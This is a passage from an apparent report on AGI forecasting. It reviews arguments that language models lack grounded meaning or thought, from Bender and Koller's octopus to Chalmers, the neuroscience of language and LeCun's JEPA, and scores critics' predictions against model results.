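where E contains expressions and I contains intents, so M is a collection of pairs (e, i). To understand e is to work out i. Someone who says "The milk has gone off" may want to stop a friend from pouring it or to send a flatmate to the shop. The sentence also has a conventional meaning that stays the same in both cases, and the listener combines it with knowledge of the situation to work out the intent. Both the conventional meaning and the intent involve something outside language.

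In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is so good at finding patterns that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because A mostly wants company. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends a compliment B used to give on similar occasions, and A may be satisfied with that. Finally a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, which the octopus cannot give. Bender and Koller add that even the compliment made sense only because A supplied the meaning.

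Their argument has five steps:

1. Meaning relates forms to something outside language.
2. Training on form alone does not provide enough information about what lies outside it.
3. A system trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning.
4. Replying well whenever people have something new to say requires connecting words to the world.
5. Such a system will therefore fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

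Bender and Koller support the claim about missing information with two more examples. In the first, a model that has read all the code on the website GitHub, but has never seen a program's inputs and outputs, has to say what a program will produce. In the second, a model that has read English text and separately seen many unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous because the training data leaves out the information the tests require.

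They also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object but not from a speaker hidden behind a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about what any learner could extract from text, because no child has read nearly as much text as language models are trained on.

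### From missing meaning to a failed test

Steps 1 to 3 could be correct and the prediction in step 5 could still be wrong. The octopus lacks both contact with the islands and information about catapults and bears, and the story does not show which gap causes it to fail. The octopus has listened to two people chatting about their days, while a language model has read engineering manuals and advice on surviving bear attacks.

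Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference. People always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise an infinite number of messages and replies. But a learner can also pick up a rule. A child who has learned to add can solve sums nobody has set before. Whether the patterns in text are rich enough to give good replies in new situations is an empirical question that no definition of meaning can settle.

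Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how their prediction could become impossible to test. Programs had begun to learn translation from separate texts in each language, without matched translations. Bender and Koller accept that if such programs became as accurate as the best conventional ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. This is consistent, but if critics respond to every success this way, no result can count against their claim. The catapult and bear examples are more useful to a forecaster because Bender and Koller said beforehand that a model would fail them.

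Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story without the prediction. In their version the castaways may never notice the switch, and the question is whether the octopus's messages would still mean anything. They made the change partly because current models often give plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. The story can therefore illustrate either a claim that such a system will fail or a claim about what its success would amount to, and people who cite it do not always say which they mean.

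Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than many readers notice. They use "language model" only for a system trained purely to predict strings of text. They exclude systems trained further on tasks that supply information beyond form, and agree that photographs or records of successful conversations could help a system learn meaning. They also concede that the code on GitHub includes tests pairing inputs with outputs, which would partially ground a learner able to recognise them. Current models learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the original argument does not cover them.

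### Replies about what text contains

In 2022, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill rejected the premise that meaning lies mainly in links to things in the world. They argued that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as "sour" does from its relations to "lemon", "sweet" and "gone off", and that a model can capture such relations from text.

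Coelho Mollo and Millière object that many networks of relations can be equally coherent, and something has to determine which one fits our world. Suppose "left" and "right" were swapped in every book. The relations between words would have the same structure, but each of these two words would now name the opposite side, and a model trained on the books could not detect the swap from the text.

That objection works against the idea that relations alone determine what a word refers to. It is much weaker as evidence that a model will fail. The model would never make a mistake in conversation with people who had read the same books. A robot following the model's directions would turn the wrong way at the first corner, but one correction would fix the problem.

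Experiments suggest that such corrections can be quite effective. In work that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick built small worlds out of text characters and showed GPT-3 what a few spatial terms stood for in them. The model could then use related terms it had not been shown, even after the researchers rotated the world. It also gave roughly the right mixture of red, green and blue for colour names outside its examples. Another group compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images and found that the two kinds arranged concepts in similar ways, with larger models more alike. A fairly simple mathematical mapping could translate between the two arrangements.

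If a few matches between words and pictures can connect a large vocabulary to the world, the lack of grounding is a smaller practical obstacle than Bender and Koller's example of the photographs suggests. This doesn't quite refute their example, in which the model gets no such matches.

In 2021 William Merrill and his co-authors analyzed the claim about missing information mathematically. They studied a learner that can find out whether a text asserts that two expressions are equal, as lines of test code do. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can construct representations that match if and only if the meanings do. If values depend on context, as they do for "it" and "here", then for some languages no program can do this. The result rules out a method guaranteed to work for all such languages, but it doesn't identify any English sentence that a model will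 get wrong.

In a second paper, in 2022, Merrill and two other co-authors reached a result more favourable to the idea that meaning can be learned from text. They assumed that writers avoid saying what they have already implied, so someone who has written "The milk has gone off" will seldom add "There is some milk". Under that assumption, a model that had learned the probabilities of such sequences perfectly would contain the information needed to tell which sentences follow from which. Real writers repeat themselves and real models are imperfect, but the proof shows that form can carry more information about meaning than the octopus story suggests.

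Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. He traces the problem to the theory that minds work by manipulating inner symbols, each of which then needs a link to the world. He says that anyone who raises it for language models has to assume either that the models think in such symbols or that a questionable theory of meaning is true. If Gubelmann is right, Harnad's argument fails at its first step. Forecasters would then have one fewer objection to consider, but they would still have no evidence from this that the models can do any particular job.

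### Reference through other people's experience

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words need a link to the world, but deny that the link has to run through the model's own senses. The final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, published in February 2026, gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

- It carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes.
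- The system has the state because carrying this information helped it succeed, through evolution, learning or training.

Smoke meets the condition about information because it indicates fire, but it cannot be wrong. Cells in the visual system evolved to detect edges, and this history of selection makes it an error, rather than merely unusual, when one of them fires and there is no edge.

Text can supply the information because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any and rely on what others have said or written, yet their words refer to uranium. A model relies on people's words in the same way, one step further removed, although people also have direct contact with many other things and a text-only model has none.

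Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning for the selection, when developers later reward accurate answers. If true answers about milk are rewarded, training preserves some of the model's states partly because they carry information about milk. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pre-training, where success means only matching the next token. They think it may produce reference in narrow areas such as board games, where a model can predict legal moves better by keeping track of the board. Their view of ordinary text prediction is therefore closer to Bender and Koller's than their conclusion suggests.

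Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body can substitute for the right history. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a neural network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would connect the word "milk" to the sight, smell and weight of a carton, but it would still succeed only by matching recordings. They apply the same reasoning to CLIP, an early model that learned to match pictures with captions. A language model also gains no grounding by merely sending commands to a separately trained robot. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics have a better claim to grounding, because they learn language, images and movement together, and training preserves some of their internal states for helping the robot act successfully.

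The part about human ratings is less secure than it looks, because raters reward what they believe. If they share a mistake about milk, training will favour the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state may have the function of tracking the truth even if it often fails to, but this reply works only if the ratings depend on the truth often enough. Automatic checks give them a stronger case. Whether a program runs or crashes doesn't depend on what anybody believes, so a model trained on the outcome has learned from something outside language.

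Other philosophers doubt that any causal account can be enough. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, objected that a thermometer understands no more than the spoilage sensor in the fridge door does, and that more complicated causes would not change this. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they work. But Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, and explicitly do not claim that the model understands language, so the objection does not apply to their claim. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the only one of their five notions of grounding that matters here, but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

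### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a position between Harnad and his critics. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, because language models already predict text extremely well without it. The other three properties do need it, they argue, because a system that only predicts has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another, cannot find out what its own actions cause, and has no outcomes to learn from.

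All of this can happen without a body. A system can learn from human ratings which results are better. It can use tools to act and observe what follows, and a digital environment with consistent rules can take the place of the physical world. Ma and Narayanan describe an agent on the internet that has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, tries several approaches and expands the ones that pay best. A cooperative person transfers the money, completes identity checks and gets past websites' barriers against bots, but contributes no ideas.

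The case against needing a body is fairly strong. If an agent with no body could have all four properties, anyone who accepts the definition must agree that a body is unnecessary. The case for needing grounding depends more on the definition, since someone who thinks prediction is enough for intelligence would not be convinced. The agent in the example also falls short of some forecasting targets. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as requiring "unaided" machines, and this agent needs somebody to prove its identity.

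Ma and Narayanan concede two points to the other side. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies, because a sufficiently rich simulated environment is hard to build. They also accept that having a body may be the only practical way to learn physical intuition, although a system could in theory learn it from recordings. The first point is doubtful for office work, because companies have already built the digital environment for their staff. The second matters for any definition of AGI that includes plumbing or nursing.

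Tan and Jaiswal take the stricter view that a body is necessary. Masi holds that meaning requires consciousness, so even a robot that handled milk expertly would mean nothing by the word "milk" unless it had subjective experience.

Harnad grants that GPT-4 can do what someone who understands can do, "to an astounding extent", but denies that it feels anything. He also says that nobody knows why a machine would need feelings to do everything a person can do, including moving around and handling things. As long as that is unknown, a lack of consciousness is no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task. Someone who concludes that AGI needs consciousness should be able to name a task that an unconscious machine could not do.

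Current training meets some of these conditions but not others. Several of the papers do not discuss all three kinds of training, so parts of this table apply a paper's condition to kinds of training it does not discuss.

| Author | Condition | Images | Human feedback | Training with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | More than running a program | No | No | No |
| Harnad | Learning by sensing and acting | Not alone | No | Probably not, if the tools are only digital |
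| Bender and Koller | Information linking words to the world and to people's intentions | Partly, if matched with text | Partly | Partly |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The right relations among concepts | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the world, and selection for carrying it | Not alone | Yes, if accuracy earns the reward | Yes, if success depends on the world |
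| Ma and Narayanan | Interaction with a consistent environment | Helpful | Yes, for telling good results from bad | Yes |
| Tan and Jaiswal | A body | No | No | Only through a robot |
| Masi | Consciousness | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Tool use meets several of these conditions because, in software, a model can reach the things its words are about. Bender and Koller themselves say that people also use language to talk about bank accounts and computer file systems. When an agent learns to carry out an instruction to delete a file, and training rewards it only if the file is gone, the word "file" is connected to the thing the user meant. The lack of grounding is therefore least convincing as an objection to forecasts about programming, the work for which forecasters have the best data. It is a stronger objection to forecasts about work with milk, patients or electrical wiring,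 which a model knows mostly from text and pictures.

### What would the model fail to do?

If AGI is defined by behaviour, an argument that meaning needs grounding can change the forecast date only if it predicts that models will fail at some task in the definition. A reader can check for such a prediction by imagining a model that does every one of those tasks as well as a person. The argument includes a prediction if its author could then say "I was wrong". If the author would say that the model still doesn't mean anything by its words, the argument is about how to interpret the model's success.

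| Author | What a model will fail to do | Does this apply to a model trained with images, feedback and tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Respond well to new situations that require connecting words to things | Not as they stated it, because they meant systems trained only on text |
| Ma and Narayanan | Without interaction, apply its abilities beyond what it was trained on | No, where it has learned by acting |
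| Harnad | Match people at sensing and handling things, though not necessarily at conversation | Yes, unless it also controls a capable robot |
| Tan and Jaiswal | Nothing specific follows from requiring a body, except for physical work | Only to physical work |
| Merrill and co-authors (2021) | Recover every meaning from assertions alone in certain formal languages | No, because the proof assumes a learner with no other information |
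| Searle | Nothing | |
| Masi | Nothing specific follows from requiring consciousness | |

The table omits Piantadosi and Hill, Gubelmann, and Coelho Mollo and Millière because they answer objections and do not predict that models will fail. They do not predict success either, since a model's words might refer to milk even if the model ran a dairy badly.

Bender and Koller's prediction therefore deserves the most attention from forecasters, even though its original terms don't cover current models. Images, ratings and tools connect a model to only some parts of the world, so someone who wants to keep the prediction can narrow it to the rest. The narrower prediction is that a model should do much worse on a new problem if its training never let it act on the things involved and see what happened, even if it has read as much about them as about software. A modest amount of practice should then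 close the gap where more text would not.

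## Judging the argument that language models cannot think

Language models might use words that refer to things and still not think, just as a shopping list can refer to milk without thinking. Critics give three main arguments that language models don't think. The first is that thought requires senses. The second is that language and thought are separate in the brain, so a model of language is not a model of thought. The third, from LeCun, is that a system trained to predict text cannot learn enough about the physical world to plan in it. Each argument rules out thought in a different range of machines, which may not include the ones that companies now build.

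### Thinking without senses

As Chalmers words it, the claim about senses is that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. "Having had" allows for a person who loses every sense but still thinks. The claim covers all possible thinkers, including machines, so one possible exception would refute it. Chalmers calls such an exception a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never sensed anything and has no mental images.

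The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed in mid-air, unable to see anything and with his limbs held apart so that they could not touch. Avicenna argued that this man would still affirm his own existence. The man has senses, though he is not using them. Chalmers imagines an AI system with no connection to the world, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He sees no contradiction in this description, and takes that as a reason to think such a system is possible unless someone can identify a hidden obstacle.

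The obstacle would have to be a discovery about what thinking is, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Chalmers considers five theories of mind that might supply one, each with a weak and a strong form.

| Theory | Weak form | Strong form, which would rule out pure thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Some concepts, such as *red*, consist partly of sensory experience | All concepts do, even *two* |
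| Externalism | Some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, require a connection to the environment | All thoughts do |
| Extended mind | Some thinking takes place partly in tools, such as a notebook | All thinking does |
| Embodied mind | Some thinking consists partly of processes in the body | All thinking does |
| Enactive mind | Some thinking consists partly of physical action | All thinking does |

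Chalmers finds the weak forms plausible and the strong forms much less so. Studies suggest that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and the evidence for the non-sensory kind is strongest in abstract subjects such as mathematics. Even Lawrence Barsalou, who thinks that all human concepts have a sensory basis, accepts that an AI system's concepts might not. Chalmers developed the theory of the extended mind with Andy Clark, and notes that their argument for it assumes that some thinking does not involve tools.

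A critic could insist that human thought has some hidden ingredient that machines lack. Chalmers suggests calling what the machines do "schminking", which meets every ordinary condition for thinking but lacks that ingredient. He doubts that the difference would be important. It would not affect whether a machine counts as AGI under a behavioural definition.

Being able to imagine a pure thinker is thin evidence that one could exist, and Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive. He also thinks that a human born without any senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. Senses might therefore be necessary for learning to think, even if someone who had already learned could think without them. This possibility matters more for language models than the floating man does, because a model starts with random numbers and has to learn everything it can do.

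Chalmers grants that a pure thinker would have a narrow mind. It could reason about numbers, causes and itself, and could wonder whether the world contains quantities that obey certain laws. But it would only partly grasp sensory concepts, and it could not know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. At best it could form a description that happened to fit him.

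Language would widen this range considerably. Chalmers's closest parallel to a language model is a "pure thinker/talker", which can take in and produce text but has no other senses. After reading enough about Obama, it could think about him in particular, much as people who have never been near uranium can refer to it.

Chalmers claims only to have answered the argument that language models cannot think because they lack senses. He does not address the arguments that thought requires biology, consciousness or an intention to communicate. He also points out that a text-only model may already have a sense. If a sense is any channel that brings in information from outside, text counts as one, and the argument doesn't apply to any language model. If senses mean sight, hearing and the like, the argument applies mainly to text-only models. If senses require experience, it applies to any machine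 that has no experiences, even one with cameras.

Adding images may also improve performance less than one would expect. A version of GPT-4 that could process images did about as well on law school exams and other standardised tests as a text-only version. Chalmers expects that a powerful enough text-only model would generally match a model that processes images on written tasks if it received the information in the images as text. But written exams are where a text-only model should most easily match one that processes images, so these exam results are poor evidence about work with physical objects.

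### Language and thought in the brain

Some people lose nearly all their language and can still think. Brain damage, often from a stroke, can cause severe aphasia, which leaves a person barely able to produce or understand a sentence. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies in which people with this condition solved mathematical problems, reasoned about cause and effect, worked out what other people believed and found their way around. The researchers who tested them checked that they had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear.

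Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers first use functional MRI, which tracks brain activity, to find each person's language network, a set of connected areas in the left hemisphere that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of invented words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". The network responds to speech, writing and sign language. When the person then does arithmetic, solves logic problems or reads computer code, the language network shows little activity. These tasks instead engage the multiple demand network, which handles difficult tasks of many kinds. Thinking about what somebody else believes engages a third network.

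People can also have good language and poor reasoning. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities of varying severity, but their grasp of word meanings and sentence structure is close to typical. Schizophrenia can impair reasoning without impairing language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

The evidence that adults can think without language is strong for the tasks researchers have tried, though not entirely clear-cut. In one study, pictures of events activated the language network, though less than sentences about the same events did, and people with severe aphasia still did the task as well as people without aphasia. Adults with aphasia also learned language before they lost it, so language may have helped build abilities that no longer depend on it.

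Deaf children whose parents do not know sign language are a better test of that possibility. Some go years with almost no language but can still learn mathematics and reason through chains of causes. However, parts of their reasoning develop late, and they miss much of what other children learn from listening to people. Language therefore seems unnecessary for thinking but very useful for learning things to think about.

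Watumull disputes this in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and is mainly for communicating with oneself. He draws on the philosophy of art and linguistic theory, but his view is hard to reconcile with the patients who think well without language. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, treat language as central to human reasoning and cite research in which people's vocabulary influenced how they remembered their experiences. Fedorenko and colleagues can accept such an influence, since they agree that words help with some tasks.

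Believing that language is central to human thought evidently does not commit someone to believing that training on language is a good route to AGI. Mumuni and Mumuni hold that language models will not reach AGI without embodiment, grounding, causal reasoning and memory.

### Fluency and competence

The brain evidence does support a warning against inferring thought from a machine's fluency. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) divides language ability into two parts. Formal competence means getting the language right, for example by writing that the keys to the kitchen cabinet "are" on the table, even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence means using language to get things done, which takes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation and working out what other people intend. The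 sentence "The milk has gone off, so put it in the tea" is formally correct, but its reasoning is wrong.

Most people can both use language and think, so listeners tend to assume that a fluent speaker can also think. Mahowald and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, concluding that a model cannot teach us about human language because it is bad at arithmetic.

"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" judged the models' formal competence in English to be close to human level. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might hear, scored 86 percent on a grammar test where people score 89 percent. Functional competence was less consistent. Models correctly handled sentences of the form "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could have trouble inferring that the semantics would improve if the syntax did. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers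 but could not reliably add three-digit ones. These results are for old models, and only the distinction between formal and functional competence is still useful to a forecaster.

Mahowald and colleagues' distinction differs from the one Bender and Koller drew between form and meaning, although *Large Language Models* (2023), a review of debates about these systems, treats the two as similar. Bender and Koller put meaning entirely outside form, while Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and sentences as part of formal competence, because the brain's language network responds to them. On the latter view, a model could know what the word "milk" means and still give bad advice about milk.

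Mahowald and colleagues also say that functional competence is not out of reach for language-based models. People convey so much of their knowledge through language that a model trained only on language could, in principle, acquire much of it. They expect separate machinery for language and thought to help, as it seems to in the brain. Engineers could build this separation in, or it might form during training. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether current models have any such division. But Mahowald and colleagues concede that a system without one could in theory behave the same way, so the lack of a division would not show that a model cannot think.

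### From the brain to a forecast

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, used the brain evidence against forecasts of AGI in an essay for The Verge. LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised it, and Futurism presented it as bad news for companies that hope to reach AGI with language models. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes his premise that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". His argument runs roughly like this:

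1. People can think without language, and can use language well while thinking badly.
2. A language model is a model of language.
3. Better language models therefore give little reason to expect human-level intelligence.

The argument uses the word "language" in two senses. In the first line, it means a system in the brain that turns thoughts into sentences and sentences into thoughts. In the second, it means text, which contains the results of whatever the rest of the brain was doing. An accountant's language network may not help her do sums, but the accounts she writes include them. A model needs more than grammar to predict the final figure in those accounts well.

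*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley, makes much the same objection. Fedorenko and colleagues wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and the reply argues that a reflection must share some structure with what it reflects. Separate brain areas do not imply separate information. This seems right, although it shows only that text contains traces of reasoning, and a model might reproduce the traces without learning to reason. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi, one of Fedorenko's two co-authors on the neuroscience paper, takes a more favourable view of language models than Riley does. He and Felix Hill have argued that the models can capture much of meaning from text.

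Forecasters can also infer very little about machines from the fact that people don't need language to think. That fact doesn't settle what a neural network can learn from text, and language models may well rely on language where people don't. Models solve more hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, whereas a person's language network shows little activity during a logic problem.

The evidence that language is insufficient for thought supports Riley's argument more. If a person can speak well and reason badly, a machine presumably can too, so anyone who expects AGI soon because chatbots are articulate is mistaken. But forecasts such as those based on METR's time horizons extrapolate from the tasks that models complete, and a fluent model that could not reason would fail most of the long tasks.

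In a reply to his critics, quoted in part in *The Larger Language Mistake*, Riley says that intelligence is such a vague concept that the human brain is the best available standard for it. He also points out that artificial neural networks began as attempts to model the brain. That is a good reason to look to neuroscience for ideas, but a forecaster who defines AGI by the work it can do already has a standard and does not need to use the brain as one.

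Riley's point about unwritten knowledge is better. People know how to ride a bicycle or play an instrument but cannot easily explain it, so this knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, hardly appears in text. The reply is that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding involves. Perhaps it would, but nobody has learned to ride from a description, so Riley's argument is stronger for physical work. Office work also involves tacit knowledge, such as when to stop checking a figure or which client to call first. A model can pick up some of this through practice with feedback, which text alone does not provide.

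Riley also predicts that language models will rearrange existing ideas and remain "a dead-metaphor machine". This is the part of his essay that results could prove wrong. He takes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, the idea that new theories begin with dissatisfaction with the old ones, and argues that a language model cannot be dissatisfied with its training data. *The Larger Language Mistake* objects that Einstein also built on earlier ideas, including those of Mach, Maxwell and Lorentz, and that Riley assumes recombination cannot produce a new theory. Riley would need to show that a feeling of dissatisfaction does something that a failed test cannot do.

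Riley words his argument to cover all language models, but his reasons mostly concern text. He later summed up his position by saying that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" for the robots that enthusiasts promise. Many people who expect AGI soon could agree with that, because companies no longer rely on text alone. The brain evidence doesn't count against machines in general either, because if people can think without language, a machine might too.

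### LeCun's case against predicting text

LeCun's own argument owes more to engineering than to neuroscience. It has three parts, about data, errors and planning.

He thinks text carries too little information about the physical world. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a language model's "knowledge begins and ends with more words". LeCun put numbers on the idea in a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. A large model of the time had read about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to

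16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

which is more than 50 times as much as the model had read.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because bytes do not measure how much a learner can use. An hour of staring at a wall counts for as many bytes as an hour of watching someone cook. People who are blind from birth get none of this visual data and still learn to reason. Text is also unusually dense with information, since people have already picked out what was worth writing down.

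That selection also leaves things out, which is the best support for LeCun's view. Mahowald and colleagues note that people mostly communicate what is new or unusual, so common sense is scarce in text. Few people have written that milk stays in the glass when you carry it slowly. But this part of the argument is about text-only models and is much weaker once developers add video, although a model can train on a lot of video without learning to predict the effects of its own actions.

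The part about errors applies to every model that produces its answer one token at a time, whatever its training data. In talks in 2023, LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If a language model makes one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct (0.999^1,000). For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that such models would need a major redesign.

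The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but both assumptions are doubtful. If ten answers of 1,000 tokens each contain ten errors in total, and the errors fall at random, about four answers will have none. If all ten errors fall in one answer because only that question was hard, the other nine answers will have no errors.

Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose the model still goes wrong once in a thousand tokens, but each token after a mistake has a 1 percent chance of correcting it. In the long run, the model will be on the right track about 91 percent of the time (0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001)), and that figure does not fall as the answer gets longer. People also write long letters and computer programs by making mistakes and fixing them.

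Even if errors are permanent, the formula does not set a limit on what models can do. The length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct is about 0.69/e, or roughly 690 tokens in LeCun's example, and halving the error rate doubles that length. The argument still gives a reason to expect trouble where a model cannot detect its own errors. Tests will often reveal a mistake in a program, but a flaw in a business plan may go unnoticed for a year.

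### Planning and the alternative

LeCun's third complaint is that language models cannot plan properly, because planning requires a world model. To plan, a system needs to predict the outcome of each possible action, compare the outcomes and choose. For example, someone pouring milk can predict, without trying it, that tilting the carton further will make the glass overflow.

This is the strongest part of LeCun's case, but how much it matters depends on the job. A programming agent does not have to predict exactly what its code will do, because it can run the code, read the error message and try again, but a robot carrying a patient has to get it right the first time. The argument therefore counts most against forecasts that include physical work, or decisions that nobody can test safely or undo. It applies to any machine without a good world model, and LeCun has to show separately that language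 models lack one. Training a system to predict text does not prevent it from forming a world model, so only experiments can show whether language models have one.

LeCun proposed an alternative in 2022, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose x is a video frame of a carton tilting over a glass, y is a frame from a second later, and a is what the hand did in between. A network called an encoder, E, turns each frame into a vector. Another network, the predictor P, tries to work out the second vector from the first one and the action. In simplified form, training reduces the distance

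‖E(y) − P(E(x), a)‖

A system that predicted the second frame pixel by pixel would have to guess the shape of every splash. A JEPA's encoder can leave out such details and keep what is predictable, such as the rising level of the milk.

If the encoder gave every frame the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Developers prevent this, for instance, by penalising vectors that vary too little. To plan, the trained system encodes a picture of the goal, runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

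The design has worked on simple physical tasks. In June 2025, Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. Meta reported that a robot arm controlled by the model could pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, in places the model had not seen before, in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This is good evidence that a system can learn to plan from video with little practice on a robot, but it gives no reason to think that language models cannot learn the same thing. The tasks were also much simpler than nursing or plumbing.

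In late 2026 the strongest general-purpose systems are still language models, and neither Meta's JEPA research nor LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, has produced a public rival to them at office work. LeCun may still be right about what language models lack. But forecasters cannot yet use his alternative to estimate when AGI will arrive, because there is no record of how its abilities grow with more data and computation on anything close to the range of work AGI would have to do.

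## Checking the objections' predictions against results

A critic's claim that language models cannot do something is a forecast. A reader can score it by recording what the critic said would fail, which kind of system would fail at it and by when, then comparing that with the results. The kind of system matters because a success by a model that has also learned from images does not refute a claim about text-only models. The date matters because no number of failures can confirm a forecast of "never", though a single success would refute it.

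### A bear, a sum and a pushed table

Bender and Koller tested their prediction on GPT-2, a text-only model from 2019. They gave it the start of a story in which a man with only some sticks is running from a bear and asks a survivalist for advice, and they kept the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, and in another he suggests strapping the sticks to one's chest. Then they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), but none gave eight. Bender and Koller argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained purely to predict text.

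Bender and Koller's claim that no amount of text could teach a model to add failed the same year. GPT-3, which OpenAI also trained purely to predict text, could add two-digit numbers. It had the same basic design as the GPT-2 they used and gained this ability through scaling, with more than 200 times as many parameters and far more training text.

The prediction about the bear is harder to check. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible answers to Bender and Koller's other example, the coconut catapult, but those models have also learned from human ratings and often from images. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the debate, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On that view, a good answer about the bear would not refute the argument, and GPT-2's bad answers were not evidence for it.

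LeCun made an equally specific claim in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. He said anyone can tell that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it was a "GPT 5000". Within about a year, OpenAI's text-trained models were answering the question correctly, and current models do so routinely. The interview may now be in their training data, but they also answer correctly when the example is a vase on a tray or a dog on a sledge.

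LeCun was probably right that few people have ever written down that an object resting on a surface moves when the surface does, but he was wrong to conclude that this can't be learned from text. Novels often describe people carrying trays of tea upstairs without spilling any, and a model has to learn the physical facts implicit in such sentences to predict them well.

His other claims are harder to check. He told the Financial Times that language models cannot reason "in any reasonable definition of the term", according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*, but the claim doesn't specify a task that a model could pass or fail. In January 2025 he said that "scaling is saturating", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. He had a point if he meant pre-training, since the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. But the leading models'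 time horizons grew about twelvefold in the year after he said this, so he was wrong if he meant progress in general. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports that he also expects language models to be largely obsolete within five years, a prediction nobody can check until about 2030.

### Predictions with dates on them

Unlike most critics, Marcus puts dates on his predictions. In March 2024 he made seven for that year, including that there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance, and no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged all seven pretty much right, with the possible exception of OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced but not released.

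For 2025, Marcus predicted in *Review of past predictions* that AGI would not arrive and that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The tasks include writing a bug-free 10,000-line program from a plain description and learning to play almost any new video game within hours. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

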